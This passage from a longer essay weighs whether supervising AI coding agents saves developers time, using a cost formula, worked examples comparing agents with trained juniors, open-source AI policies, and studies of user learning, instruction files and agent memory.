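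Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, estimates how much of this reading a person can do. He wrote the essay about a year before publishing it, in response to people who say the tool is like an intern whose work you just have to review. Citing research on how well people find defects in other people's code, he limits an effective review to about an hour and about 400 lines. He allows a developer 10 to 40 such hours a week and considers the lower end more realistic. This comes to 800 to 3,200 lines per working day, including tests and configuration files, however fast the tool writes.

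Depierre argues that this ceiling would be the same even if the tool hardly ever made a mistake, because someone has to read the code to find out whether it is correct. The same limits apply to reading a junior's code, but a junior writes more slowly, and after a year a reviewer may read only the risky parts of a change. If the reviewer must always read everything, faster writing by the tool soon stops saving time.

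His calculation assumes careful review of every line, but many developers do not work that way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 69% of about 200 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Only 56% said they inspected the changed lines, while 63% compared the result with the requirements and 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. A developer who reads less than Depierre recommends can accept more code than his ceiling allows, but may later spend some of the time saved fixing bugs.

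### The arithmetic of a single task

Glyph's formula, which the export example used without waiting time or price, puts these costs together. In full, the Futzing Fraction is

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

where

- W is the time a person takes to write one prompt
- I is the time the tool takes to produce one result, while the person waits
- C is the time a person takes to check that result
- E is the price of one attempt, converted into the amount of a person's time that the same money would buy
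- P is the acceptance rate
- H is the time a person would take to do the task without the tool

Dividing by P turns the time for one attempt into the average time to get a usable result. Let N be the average number of attempts needed. The user always makes one attempt, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − P, they start over and need another N attempts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − P)N, which gives N = 1/P. Dividing by H then compares the average time with the time needed to do the job by hand. The tool saves time if this ratio is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1.

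Glyph tries the formula on a task that would take a person 45 minutes. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, waiting takes one, checking takes another five, and the price is equivalent to about a second of the person's time. If half of the attempts are usable, the fraction is 0.49, so the tool takes about half as long as the person would. If one in three is usable, the fraction is 0.73. At one in four it is 0.98, which saves almost no time, and at one in five it is 1.22, so using the tool takes longer than doing the task by hand. Glyph chose these figures to favour the tool, and five minutes is a short time to check 45 minutes of work.

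In August 2025, before coding agents improved that November, Glyph expected P to be at most one half in practice, because users almost always have to prompt more than once. If nine attempts in ten were usable, his own example would give a fraction of 0.27. But he had not changed his mind about the tools by January 2026, when he wrote in *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* that generative AI probably still made people less productive overall, and that an impressive success was no more evidence against this than a picture of a slot machine paying out.

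The slot machine comparison also explains why he distrusts people's impressions of their own productivity. Someone who spends ten minutes on a prompt and gets nothing useful soon forgets it, but remembers the prompt that did four hours' work, and may not notice the six hours they spent on prompts before it. This is a good reason to count attempts and time the checks, but it doesn't show that most attempts fail. If nine in ten succeed, the formula's result depends much more on C, and in Glyph's example the tool would still break even with 34 minutes of checking per attempt.

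Glyph's calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose that a tool succeeds nine times in ten on half of its tasks and one time in ten on the other half. Half of all first attempts succeed, which suggests two attempts per task, but the actual average is 5.6 because the hard tasks average ten attempts. After one failed attempt, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt will succeed falls from 50% to 18%. A user who then gives up and writes the code by hand avoids most of the wasted attempts. Feedback within the conversation may raise the odds again, but a user who expects a fifth attempt to succeed because the first four failed is making the gambler's mistake that Glyph warns about.

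The formula also assumes that the person checks every result fully. Glyph insists on full checking because the usual signs that a person knows a subject, such as fluent use of its vocabulary, don't show whether a model's answer is correct. If the checking is poor, the formula makes the tool look better than it is. For example, if a tool produces a usable result half the time, and each attempt takes five minutes to prompt and twenty to check properly, each usable result takes fifty minutes. A hurried supervisor who checks for only five minutes might miss half of the bad results. That supervisor would accept three attempts in four and spend about thirteen minutes on each accepted result, but a third of the accepted results would be faulty. The formula doesn't account for the later consequences of those faults.

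### The same task, many times over

The Futzing Fraction describes a single task or the average of many, so showing what learning adds requires a calculation over a series of tasks with the same supervisor. The example below uses invented figures and counts only the supervisor's time per accepted task, (W + C)/P. It leaves out waiting, since a supervisor can do something else while a junior or an agent works, as well as the junior's salary and the price of the tool. Each task would take the supervisor 60 minutes alone.

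| Who does the task | W (minutes) | C (minutes) | P | Supervisor's time | Compared with doing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New junior | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | 90 minutes | Loses 30 minutes |
| Trained junior | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 17 minutes | Saves 43 minutes |
| Tool, quick to check | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 minutes | Saves 10 minutes |
| Tool, slow to check | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 70 minutes | Loses 10 minutes |

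Suppose the loss on the junior's work shrinks steadily from 30 minutes a task to nothing over the first 40 tasks. The average loss is 15 minutes a task, so the supervisor ends up 600 minutes behind. If the junior works at the trained rate from then on, the next 14 tasks recover all of that time.

The tool that is quick to check saves ten minutes on every task, starting with the first. By the time the junior has finished training, the tool has saved 400 minutes, and it stays ahead of the junior in total time saved until the seventieth task. A team that expects only fifty such tasks would save more of the supervisor's time with the tool. Over several hundred tasks, the junior saves far more, provided the junior stays.

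The tool that is slow to check also behaves the same way every time, so the supervisor loses ten minutes on each task, or 1,000 minutes over a hundred tasks. On the first task, that is less than the thirty minutes lost with the junior. Someone used to training people might reasonably accept a ten-minute loss at that stage, but because the tool doesn't learn, the loss is a reason to stop using it for this kind of work.

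Most of the trained junior's advantage comes from needing shorter instructions and less checking. If only the acceptance rate had risen, from 0.5 to 0.9, the supervisor's time would have fallen from 90 minutes to 50. If only the instructions and checking had become shorter, the time would have fallen to 30. A vendor can raise a tool's acceptance rate by releasing a better model, but the supervisor gets the rest of the saving only if checking less also becomes safe.

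### When each task has to pay for itself

If the tool doesn't learn from corrections, time lost now isn't recovered later, so each kind of task has to save time on its own. In the example, W + C must therefore be less than P × H. If the instructions take five minutes to write, checking an hour's work must take less than 25 minutes at an acceptance rate of one half, or less than 49 minutes at nine in ten.

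Some open-source projects, where volunteers review code sent in by strangers, have written this reasoning into their rules. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains it for Zig, a programming language. Maintainers, who run the project, could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to get a newcomer's version ready to accept. They help newcomers anyway, because most of a contributor's value to the project comes later. One long-standing contributor, for example, has written cryptography code whose value Cro says he couldn't begin to estimate. He calls this approach contributor poker because maintainers bet on the person rather than on the first piece of code.

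Zig bans contributions made with AI. Most of the AI-assisted contributions it received were poor, including some that did not compile and first contributions of ten thousand lines. Cro accepts that a good contributor could in theory use a language model, but given that record, he thinks it is irrational to bet on people who use AI while so many others want to contribute. Godot (2026), an open-source game engine, gave a reason closer to the learning argument when it announced its own restrictions. It says its reviewers find a tedious job rewarding because they feel they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer, whereas language models "can't learn from specific feedback".

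LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read and review everything the model writes before asking anyone else to look at it. Under its "golden rule", a contribution must be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. LLVM explains that maintainers used to review almost any change because submitting one suggested that the person might stay. A submission is a less reliable sign of that when a model can produce the change in minutes.

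The policy also forbids using AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which are small, usually not urgent, and meant for newcomers to learn from. Even if a tool fixed one perfectly, the project might gain little, because most of the value lay in what a newcomer would have learned.

These policies don't prove that AI-written code takes more effort to review than it is worth, because the projects were also short of reviewers and worried about who would take responsibility for the code. Their maintainers are worse off than a developer who uses a coding agent directly, because they review code that a stranger got from a tool, and the stranger may pass their comments to the model without reading them.

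A developer who supervises an agent directly can apply LLVM's rule to each kind of task separately. If half of the developer's tasks take 20 minutes to check, as with the better tool in the example, and the other half take 30, delegating all of them saves no time overall, because the gains and losses cancel out. Delegating only the quick-to-check tasks and doing the rest by hand saves ten minutes on each delegated task.

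## The case that the user is the one who learns

A developer who is new to a tool doesn't know which tasks are quick to check, so they can't delegate only those. The main reply to critics of the junior comparison is that supervising the tool teaches the supervisor this kind of thing. Someone who has rejected ten bad results has seen some of the ways the tool goes wrong. They may write better instructions for the eleventh task, check a different part of the result more closely, or write the code by hand. The model's weights haven't changed, but the task takes less of the supervisor's time.

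According to this reply, supervising an AI coding tool pays off because the user learns, rather than the tool. This holds only if users get better with practice, and if the improvement comes from using the tool rather than from what they already knew.

### What there is to learn

A user first has to learn when not to use the tool. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. In that last case, the developer has to predict how well the agent will do, which is hard without having seen it try similar tasks. The survey also found that 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 41% used different models for different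 stages, such as planning and coding.

Users also have to learn how much to specify. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reviews research on older tools that complete code as a programmer types. That research suggests that the exact wording of a request may matter little, but that leaving out key information makes success much less likely. In the export example, it hardly matters whether the user asks the tool to "write" or "create" the function, but it matters a lot whether the user mentions that the order system returns a hundred records at a time, unless the agent can find that out from the code. Experience helps users guess what the agent will find for itself.

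Users also choose how much of a task to hand over at once. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already worked on. The developers resolved about half the issues, and those who worked through an issue step by step succeeded more often than those who gave the agent the whole issue at once. The developers chose their own approach, so those who worked step by step may have differed in other ways.

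The most detailed account of what a supervisor looks for comes from Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), she listed where she had to steer coding agents over several months of changing existing code. Even in successful sessions, she "intervened, corrected and steered all the time". She grouped the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would spread if nobody caught them.

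| When the mistake does harm | What the agent did | What was wrong, or what would have been better |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code is saved to the project | Changed a Docker build's processor settings to fix an error | The error came from copying in packages built for a different type of processor |
| While the team is working on the feature | Gave a Docker build more memory when it ran out | Finding out why the build needed so much |
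| While the team is working on the feature | Tried to move every part of a web interface to a new technology at once | Moving one part first and connecting it to the rest of the system |
| While the team is working on the feature | Created two commands for starting an application | Creating one |
| Weeks or months later | Wrote new tests that repeated existing ones | Adding to the existing tests |
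| Weeks or months later | Built a component that the project already had | Reusing it |
| Weeks or months later | Built an elaborate component for displaying data | Building only what the project needed at the time |

Böckeler spotted the cause of the processor error quickly because she had often seen the same problem in her own work. She also writes that her more than twenty years of programming mattered most for the mistakes that do harm weeks or months later. Much of what looks like skill with the tool is therefore programming skill she had before she used an agent. Supervising agents added only the knowledge of which of these mistakes to expect. For example, whenever an agent changes the styling of a web page, she goes through the result and removes redundant styles, sometimes a great many.

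Her grouping also suggests that users learn about some mistakes much sooner than others. If the code doesn't run, the user finds out within minutes. If an agent keeps adding tests that duplicate each other, the user may find out only when a small change to the program makes a dozen tests fail, and may not connect the failures with a session two months earlier. A user who learns only from consequences will therefore learn first about the mistakes that do the least harm. Someone who already knows why duplicated tests are a problem can learn from them on the day the agent writes them.

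Experience also helped Böckeler recognise when a session was no longer worth saving. She advises stopping as soon as you feel overwhelmed by what is going on, then either revising the prompt and starting a new session or writing the code by hand. A new session clears the failed attempts from the agent's context, and she found that agents followed instructions less reliably as sessions got longer.

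Böckeler wrote her list in March 2025, and an agent from late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes and some different ones. The list is still a good example of what a supervisor can learn.

### What the learning is worth

The invented figures from the last section illustrate how much time such knowledge could save. With the tool that is quick to check, a new user spends five minutes on instructions and twenty on checking, and half of the attempts are usable. The tool stays the same, but with practice the user gives it more suitable tasks, which raises the usable share to 80%, and checks mainly where it tends to fail, which cuts checking to fifteen minutes.

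| What the user has learned | W (minutes) | C (minutes) | P | Supervisor's time | Saved on a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Where to check | 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Which tasks to hand over | 5 | 20 | 0.8 | 31 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Both | 5 | 15 | 0.8 | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |

Learning halves the time the user spends getting a usable result. That is a large gain, but the trained junior in the earlier example still took less of the supervisor's time, at 17 minutes a task.

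If the user achieves the higher acceptance rate by not delegating unsuitable tasks, they save the 35 minutes only on the tasks they still delegate. Out of every hundred tasks, a new user who delegates all of them saves 1,000 minutes, while an experienced user who delegates 60 saves 2,100. An experienced user who delegates only 29 still saves slightly more than the new user, so being selective saves more time overall unless very few tasks are suitable.

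Learning also changes what to do about a tool that loses time. The tool that is slow to check lost the supervisor ten minutes a task, but that is a reason to stop using it for that kind of work only if the user isn't getting any better. Suppose that over forty tasks the same user gradually goes from losing ten minutes a task to saving 35. The user loses about 45 minutes in total over the first nine tasks and makes them up over the next nine. Patience with the tool would then have been worthwhile, for the same reason as patience with a junior. Someone who has lost ten minutes on each of the last fifty tasks, though, probably isn't improving and has good reason to stop.

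The calculation assumes that better results don't require much longer instructions. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* disputes this in reply to readers who blamed an earlier failure on bad prompting. Its writer looked up a prompt from LiveBench, a set of tests for comparing models, and found a full specification with three worked examples, a list of constraints and some starter code. The article argues that anyone who has to write all that may as well write the program. In the earlier example, a user who reached the 0.8 acceptance rate by spending 30 minutes on instructions would need 56 minutes for each usable result, which would remove almost all of the benefit.

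The LiveBench prompt is a poor guide to what users have to write, because it is a test question for a model that can't look at any other code. An agent working in a real project can read existing functions and run the tests. But the objection is partly right, because a user who learns to respond to every mistake by adding another paragraph to the instructions may get better results and still lose time.

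### Knowing the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of the expertise users bring to a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcript of each session and rated the user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

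Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. The researchers then compared sessions from the same month in which people in the same broad occupational group did the same kind of work, on the same subject and of similar estimated value.

| | Novice | More expert users |
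|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned without any code | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Recovering requires much of what Böckeler describes, including recognising a wrong diagnosis and redirecting the agent. Experts also got more work out of each prompt. In a typical novice session, one prompt led to about five actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command, compared with twelve in an expert session.

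These differences are large, but the study measured knowledge of the subject, not practice with the tool. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. Yet the engineer might have used Claude Code every day for a year, while the accountant might be using it for the first time.

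The study therefore supports the claim that what the supervisor knows affects the result, even when the model is the same. It gives little support to the claim that people gain that knowledge by supervising the tool. The ratings may partly reflect skill with the tool, because practised users might also give more precise directions and ask for more verification, but the study can't show how much.

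The rating also isn't fully independent of the result. If Claude has to keep correcting the user, the user looks less expert and the session is less likely to succeed. This overlap could explain some of the gap between novices and experts, though probably not all of it, since the gap is wide and remains when the sessions are otherwise similar.

Most of the benefit came from reaching the intermediate level, and experts did only a little better. Working in software also made a modest difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software occupations had a verified success, compared with 29% of those run by everyone else. Novices could therefore benefit a lot if supervising a tool teaches them enough about a subject to reach the intermediate level. People who are already competent have much less to gain from learning more of the subject, so any further improvement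 would have to come mostly from learning how the tool behaves.

### Practice with the tool

The best-known test of AI coding tools, which also produced the best-known argument about whether people learn to use them, was a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

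The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but the trial is still useful because the researchers checked whether more practice reduced the slowdown. The slowdown was about the same when they left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and it did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor.

One developer in the trial had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was faster with AI. In a blog post, Willison (2025) took this as a sign that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before.

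Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than those in this trial, so inexperience could not explain the different result. Over 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models, which most outside reviewers had considered the main skill. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not measure these. Willison agreed that no single cause was likely to explain the result, though he found the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects the most tempting explanation.

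After the paper came out, a second developer corrected an earlier answer and told the researchers about having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks changes the estimate for people with over 50 hours of Cursor use from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. That is still better than a 19% slowdown, but the estimate rests on two people, so the trial neither shows nor rules out that developers improve after more hours of use.

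Rush also pointed out that developers who rely on AI for hundreds of hours may get worse at working without it. Any study comparing experienced users' work with and without AI would then show a growing benefit, even if the users were no faster with the tool than when they started.

The developers' beliefs about their own speed are the finding hardest to reconcile with the idea that users learn which tasks to hand over. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. They were free not to use AI on any task, so if they had known where it wouldn't help, being allowed to use it should not have made them slower. Learning from experience requires noticing when something has gone badly, and these developers had spent many hours with the tools without noticing the slowdown. This supports Glyph's advice to count attempts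 and time the checks, because practice without such a record can make users more confident but no better at choosing tasks.

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are hard to use. Ten developers from the first trial returned and now took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI. The estimate for the 47 new developers was 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The plausible range for the returning developers, for example, runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

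The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be attributed to practice alone, because the returning developers had better tools as well as more experience. The gap between the two groups of developers doesn't isolate the effect of experience either, because the groups worked on different projects.

The people and tasks in the study had changed too. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. These choices also show that many developers had formed firm views about which tasks suit an agent. They may well have been right by then, but the experiment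 can't confirm it because they held back the tasks that would have tested those views.

A newer METR experiment shows how much a better model can speed up work without any learning by the user. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, and each was randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which is 1.8 times as fast. Someone who switched from the older model to the newer one over a few months could easily credit such a gain to their own growing skill.

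A small study at a German company that programs industrial robots shows that users don't necessarily learn even the simple lessons. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) gave four experienced engineers similar sets of tasks on two days eight weeks apart. The engineers did some tasks with an agent and some without, and could use the agent in their daily work between the two days. With the agent, they finished 3 of 12 tasks in time on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, when one engineer was absent. Without it, they finished 9 of 12 and 5 of 9.

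The chat records show that the engineers asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and that it often rewrote large parts of the code in response. Its first answer was often a good start, but it drifted away from correct solutions as the conversation went on. The engineers could have avoided much of this by making the small changes by hand, but eight weeks later they were still asking the agent to do everything.

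Some results improved on the second day. The code made with the agent broke the company's programming rules 16 times, down from 25 on the first day, and the engineers complained less about the agent's errors and more about the difficulty of explaining the task. Fares and Herbold see a strong learning curve in their results. However, between the two days they had also given the agent the programming language's manual and a file of project rules, and they think the manual is why the code broke fewer rules. The agent used an open-weight model, run on the company's own server, that was much weaker than the leading models of the time.

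The only engineer to finish a task with the agent on the second day was the one who used AI almost daily, while the most experienced robot programmer finished none. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered at least as much as experience with robots, whereas Anthropic's study emphasises knowledge of the subject. With only four engineers, this is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding. Both kinds of knowledge may matter, and people who are already experts in the subject, as all four engineers were, may differ mainly in how well they use the tool.

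### Do users improve, or do the better ones stay?

The largest dataset on practice comes from Anthropic's chatbot rather than its coding agent. *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. A model judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the longer-term users were about five percentage points more likely to succeed.

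Some of that gap could exist because experienced users ask for different things. When the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap fell to about three points. It was about four points when they also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a result, and less likely to hand over a task and accept whatever came back.

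Anthropic considers this consistent with learning by doing, but discusses two other explanations. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Comparing people on the same task doesn't rule out either explanation.

Experienced users could have a higher success rate than new ones without any learning if less successful users are more likely to quit. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 50% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 70%, and nobody improves. Suppose also that over six months, 60% of the less successful users quit, but only 20% of the more successful ones do. New users then succeed 60% of the time on average, while those who stay for six months succeed about 63% of the time. This three-point gap is about as large as the one Anthropic found within tasks.

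To separate learning from self-selection, researchers would have to follow the same people as they gain experience, while keeping the model and the kind of task the same. METR's first trial came closest, because it recorded how many hours each developer had used Cursor, and it found no clear improvement within the first 50 hours. The Anthropic data covers far more people and much longer periods, but "six months" there means time since sign-up, not how much someone used Claude.

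Users probably learn something useful, since the advice of people like Böckeler is specific and they can explain why it works. How much time the learning saves is unknown. The fall from 50 minutes to 25 in the example is possible, but no study has yet measured anything like it for practice alone.

### Five supervisors and one junior

Even if users learn as much as juniors, the two kinds of learning benefit different people. A senior who teaches a junior gets the time back only while they work together, and other colleagues or a later employer may get most of the benefit. A user who finds out that an agent writes redundant tests keeps that knowledge and can use it the same afternoon. The seniors at the online retailer got no reward for detailed feedback, but a user who spends time learning a tool doesn't need a reward from anyone else, because they save their own time later.

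The company benefits less. In Gary Becker's terms, knowing how Claude Code tends to fail is general knowledge, useful at any employer that uses the tool, while knowing where it goes wrong in this company's order system is firm-specific. When an experienced user leaves, the company loses both kinds of knowledge, just as it would if a trained junior left. The company still has the tool, but its next user may have to learn about it from the beginning.

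Users can pass on part of what they know. Böckeler suggests that teams keep a "go-wrong" log of cases where AI-written code caused trouble, and discuss it weekly. A colleague can quickly learn from a log that agents often forget the hundred-order limit, but the skill of recognizing when a session has gone wrong is harder to write down. Fares and Herbold recommend that companies train people in when to delegate and when to make a change by hand.

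A junior developer corrected by five colleagues can combine their lessons, and all five later get better work. When the same five people correct an AI coding tool, the fifth still starts with the same tool as the first. Each person learns only from their own sessions unless they talk to one another, so all five may discover the same fault separately.

This can still take less time than training a junior. With the figures used earlier, five people who each lose 45 minutes while learning the slow-to-check tool lose 225 minutes in total, compared with 600 minutes for training one junior. What one person learns about a tool also applies to every agent they run, whereas a junior can work only so many hours a week.

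But supervisors learn from juniors too. They find out which tasks a particular junior can handle, how much to explain and what to look for in the code, which is part of why a trained junior takes less time to instruct and check. The supervisor's learning is therefore not an advantage of tools over people. On this account, correcting a tool teaches only the user, while correcting a junior can teach the junior as well.

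The user's learning also has a limit that the junior's doesn't. A junior can go from writing functions to designing features and reviewing other people's work. A user who learns to choose tasks perfectly can raise the acceptance rate to 1, but each result in the example would still take twenty minutes, five for the instructions and fifteen for the checking. To save more time with the same tool, the user would have to shorten the instructions or check less.

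## The case that the tool improves by other routes

The limit on what users can gain by learning holds only if the tool stays the same, which it rarely does for long. A supervisor can write a correction into a file that the agent reads in every session. The vendor can train the model on users' reactions to its work, or release a better model. An AI coding tool can therefore learn in some ways, but only the written correction does much for the supervisor who made it.

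### Writing a correction down

Suppose the senior developer in the export example writes in the project's instruction file that the order system returns at most a hundred records at a time, so code must keep requesting records until it has them all. The agent's harness adds that instruction to the context at the start of every later session, which makes the fault less likely.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding a line to the instructions file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when users retype a correction from the previous session. Users can write instructions for themselves, for one project or, on centrally managed computers, for a whole company. The project's file is stored with its code, so colleagues get the new line when they next update their copy. Users can also attach a rule to certain folders or file types, so that it loads only when Claude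 opens a matching file.

Claude Code keeps its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which also records build commands and debugging discoveries. It is on by default but doesn't save notes in every session, and only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of each session. The notes are stored in a folder on the user's computer, so a colleague's agent doesn't normally read them.

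*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of coding agents, found five that kept no notes between tasks, though some of them loaded instructions that users had written. In another agent, Cline, the model itself writes lasting instructions.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains that products tend to store lessons as text or tools instead of changing the model's weights because people can limit lessons stored this way to one project, inspect them and undo them. It also warns that storing a lesson does not show that it improves later work.

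### Tests of instruction files

The largest controlled test so far found little improvement from instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each pairing attempted every task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The researchers also tried generated files on 300 tasks from popular projects. They judged every attempt by running tests on the finished code.

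| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 138 | 2.4% higher | Up to 19% higher |
| Generated by the agent | 138 | 2% lower | 23% higher |
| Generated by the agent | 300 | 0.5% lower | 20% higher |

No change in success was large enough to distinguish from zero. The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which cost more without solving more tasks. Overviews of the codebase, which many files include, did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

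*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its runs without the project's context file and 56% with it. For Codex, the rates were 59% and 57%. With so few tasks, the study would probably have missed a moderate effect.

In one near miss that Khatri describes, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a failure and then retried. In another, the agent built a whole optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in design and precision, which a file of project facts could not supply.

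The files did sometimes save time. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. That comparison covers only five tasks, so the difference may be due to chance.

Both studies measured whether the code worked, but people also use instruction files for other purposes. A rule about which date library to use can save a reviewer from making the same comment every week without making any more tests pass. Both studies also tested the files unchanged, full of general advice, so their results are little evidence of what a single line does when someone adds it after a particular failure. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites one experiment in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen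 ones, and another in which rules naming concrete commands or file paths produced most of the benefit.

### Notes from past mistakes

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether lessons from earlier work in a project help with later tasks. For each of 111 tasks, the researchers found a lesson that improved one model's results and gave it to five other models. Success rates rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for four of them and stayed the same for the fifth, but none of the gains was clearly different from zero. The researchers also had four existing memory systems choose a lesson from the project's history. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the model did no better than it did without memory. Even when a useful lesson exists, a memory system may not find it or may store it in an unhelpful form.

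Guo and colleagues came closest to testing a supervisor's correction. Without notes, their agents repeated security flaws in new sessions about as often as agents that had never been corrected. The researchers also asked the agents to write down what they had learned, and the agents did so in 28 of 36 cases. In a new session with the note, the flaw appeared in 13.9% of attempts at a variant of the same problem, compared with 36.7% without any earlier correction. The note worked as well as having the original conversation in context.

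On different problems with the same type of flaw, the rate was 13.9% with the note and 18.3% without an earlier correction, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half the notes tied the lesson to particular functions or fields in the original task. The wording of advice mattered a great deal when Guo and colleagues gave agents guidance without any earlier correction.

| Guidance | Attempts with the flaw |
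|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a published guide to secure coding | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles from the guide | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions for the exact task | 6.9% |

The first three kinds of guidance had no measurable effect. Instructions for the exact task worked best, but someone has to know about the flaw in advance and write new instructions for every task. For the export bug, "write reliable code" would be too general, and "the customer export must continue past the hundredth order" would not cover invoices. A note saying that any function listing the company's records must fetch every page would cover both.

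Guo and colleagues then built a system, PRECEPT, that revises such principles after an agent's failures. It keeps a revision only if new runs show that the code is more secure and still works. On kinds of problem that it had not used for revisions, the secure share of the agents' working code rose from about 80% to at least 97%. An agent can therefore apply a lesson to new cases from text alone, so the third premise of the argument for juniors can hold for a tool as well. But PRECEPT needs tasks with security tests and many repeated runs, while most supervisors just type a line without testing whether it works.

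Someone also has to make sure the lesson gets written down, because Guo and colleagues' agents recorded lessons only when asked. Some developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* had already handled this with a rule telling the agent to record what it learned from past mistakes.

### Why agents break rules they have read

A model may fail to follow an instruction in its context, so it is less likely to follow every rule in a long list than in a short one, even if it follows each rule equally well. If it follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all 20 36% of the time.

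Extra rules can also make a model less likely to follow each one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) asked models to keep lines of code below a certain length. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 99% of the time when this was the only style rule and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Newer models handle long lists better, but *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the decline as a repeatedly confirmed finding. It cites a test that gave 20 models 10 to 500 rules, in which the strongest models followed the rules reliably up to a point and then got worse quickly.

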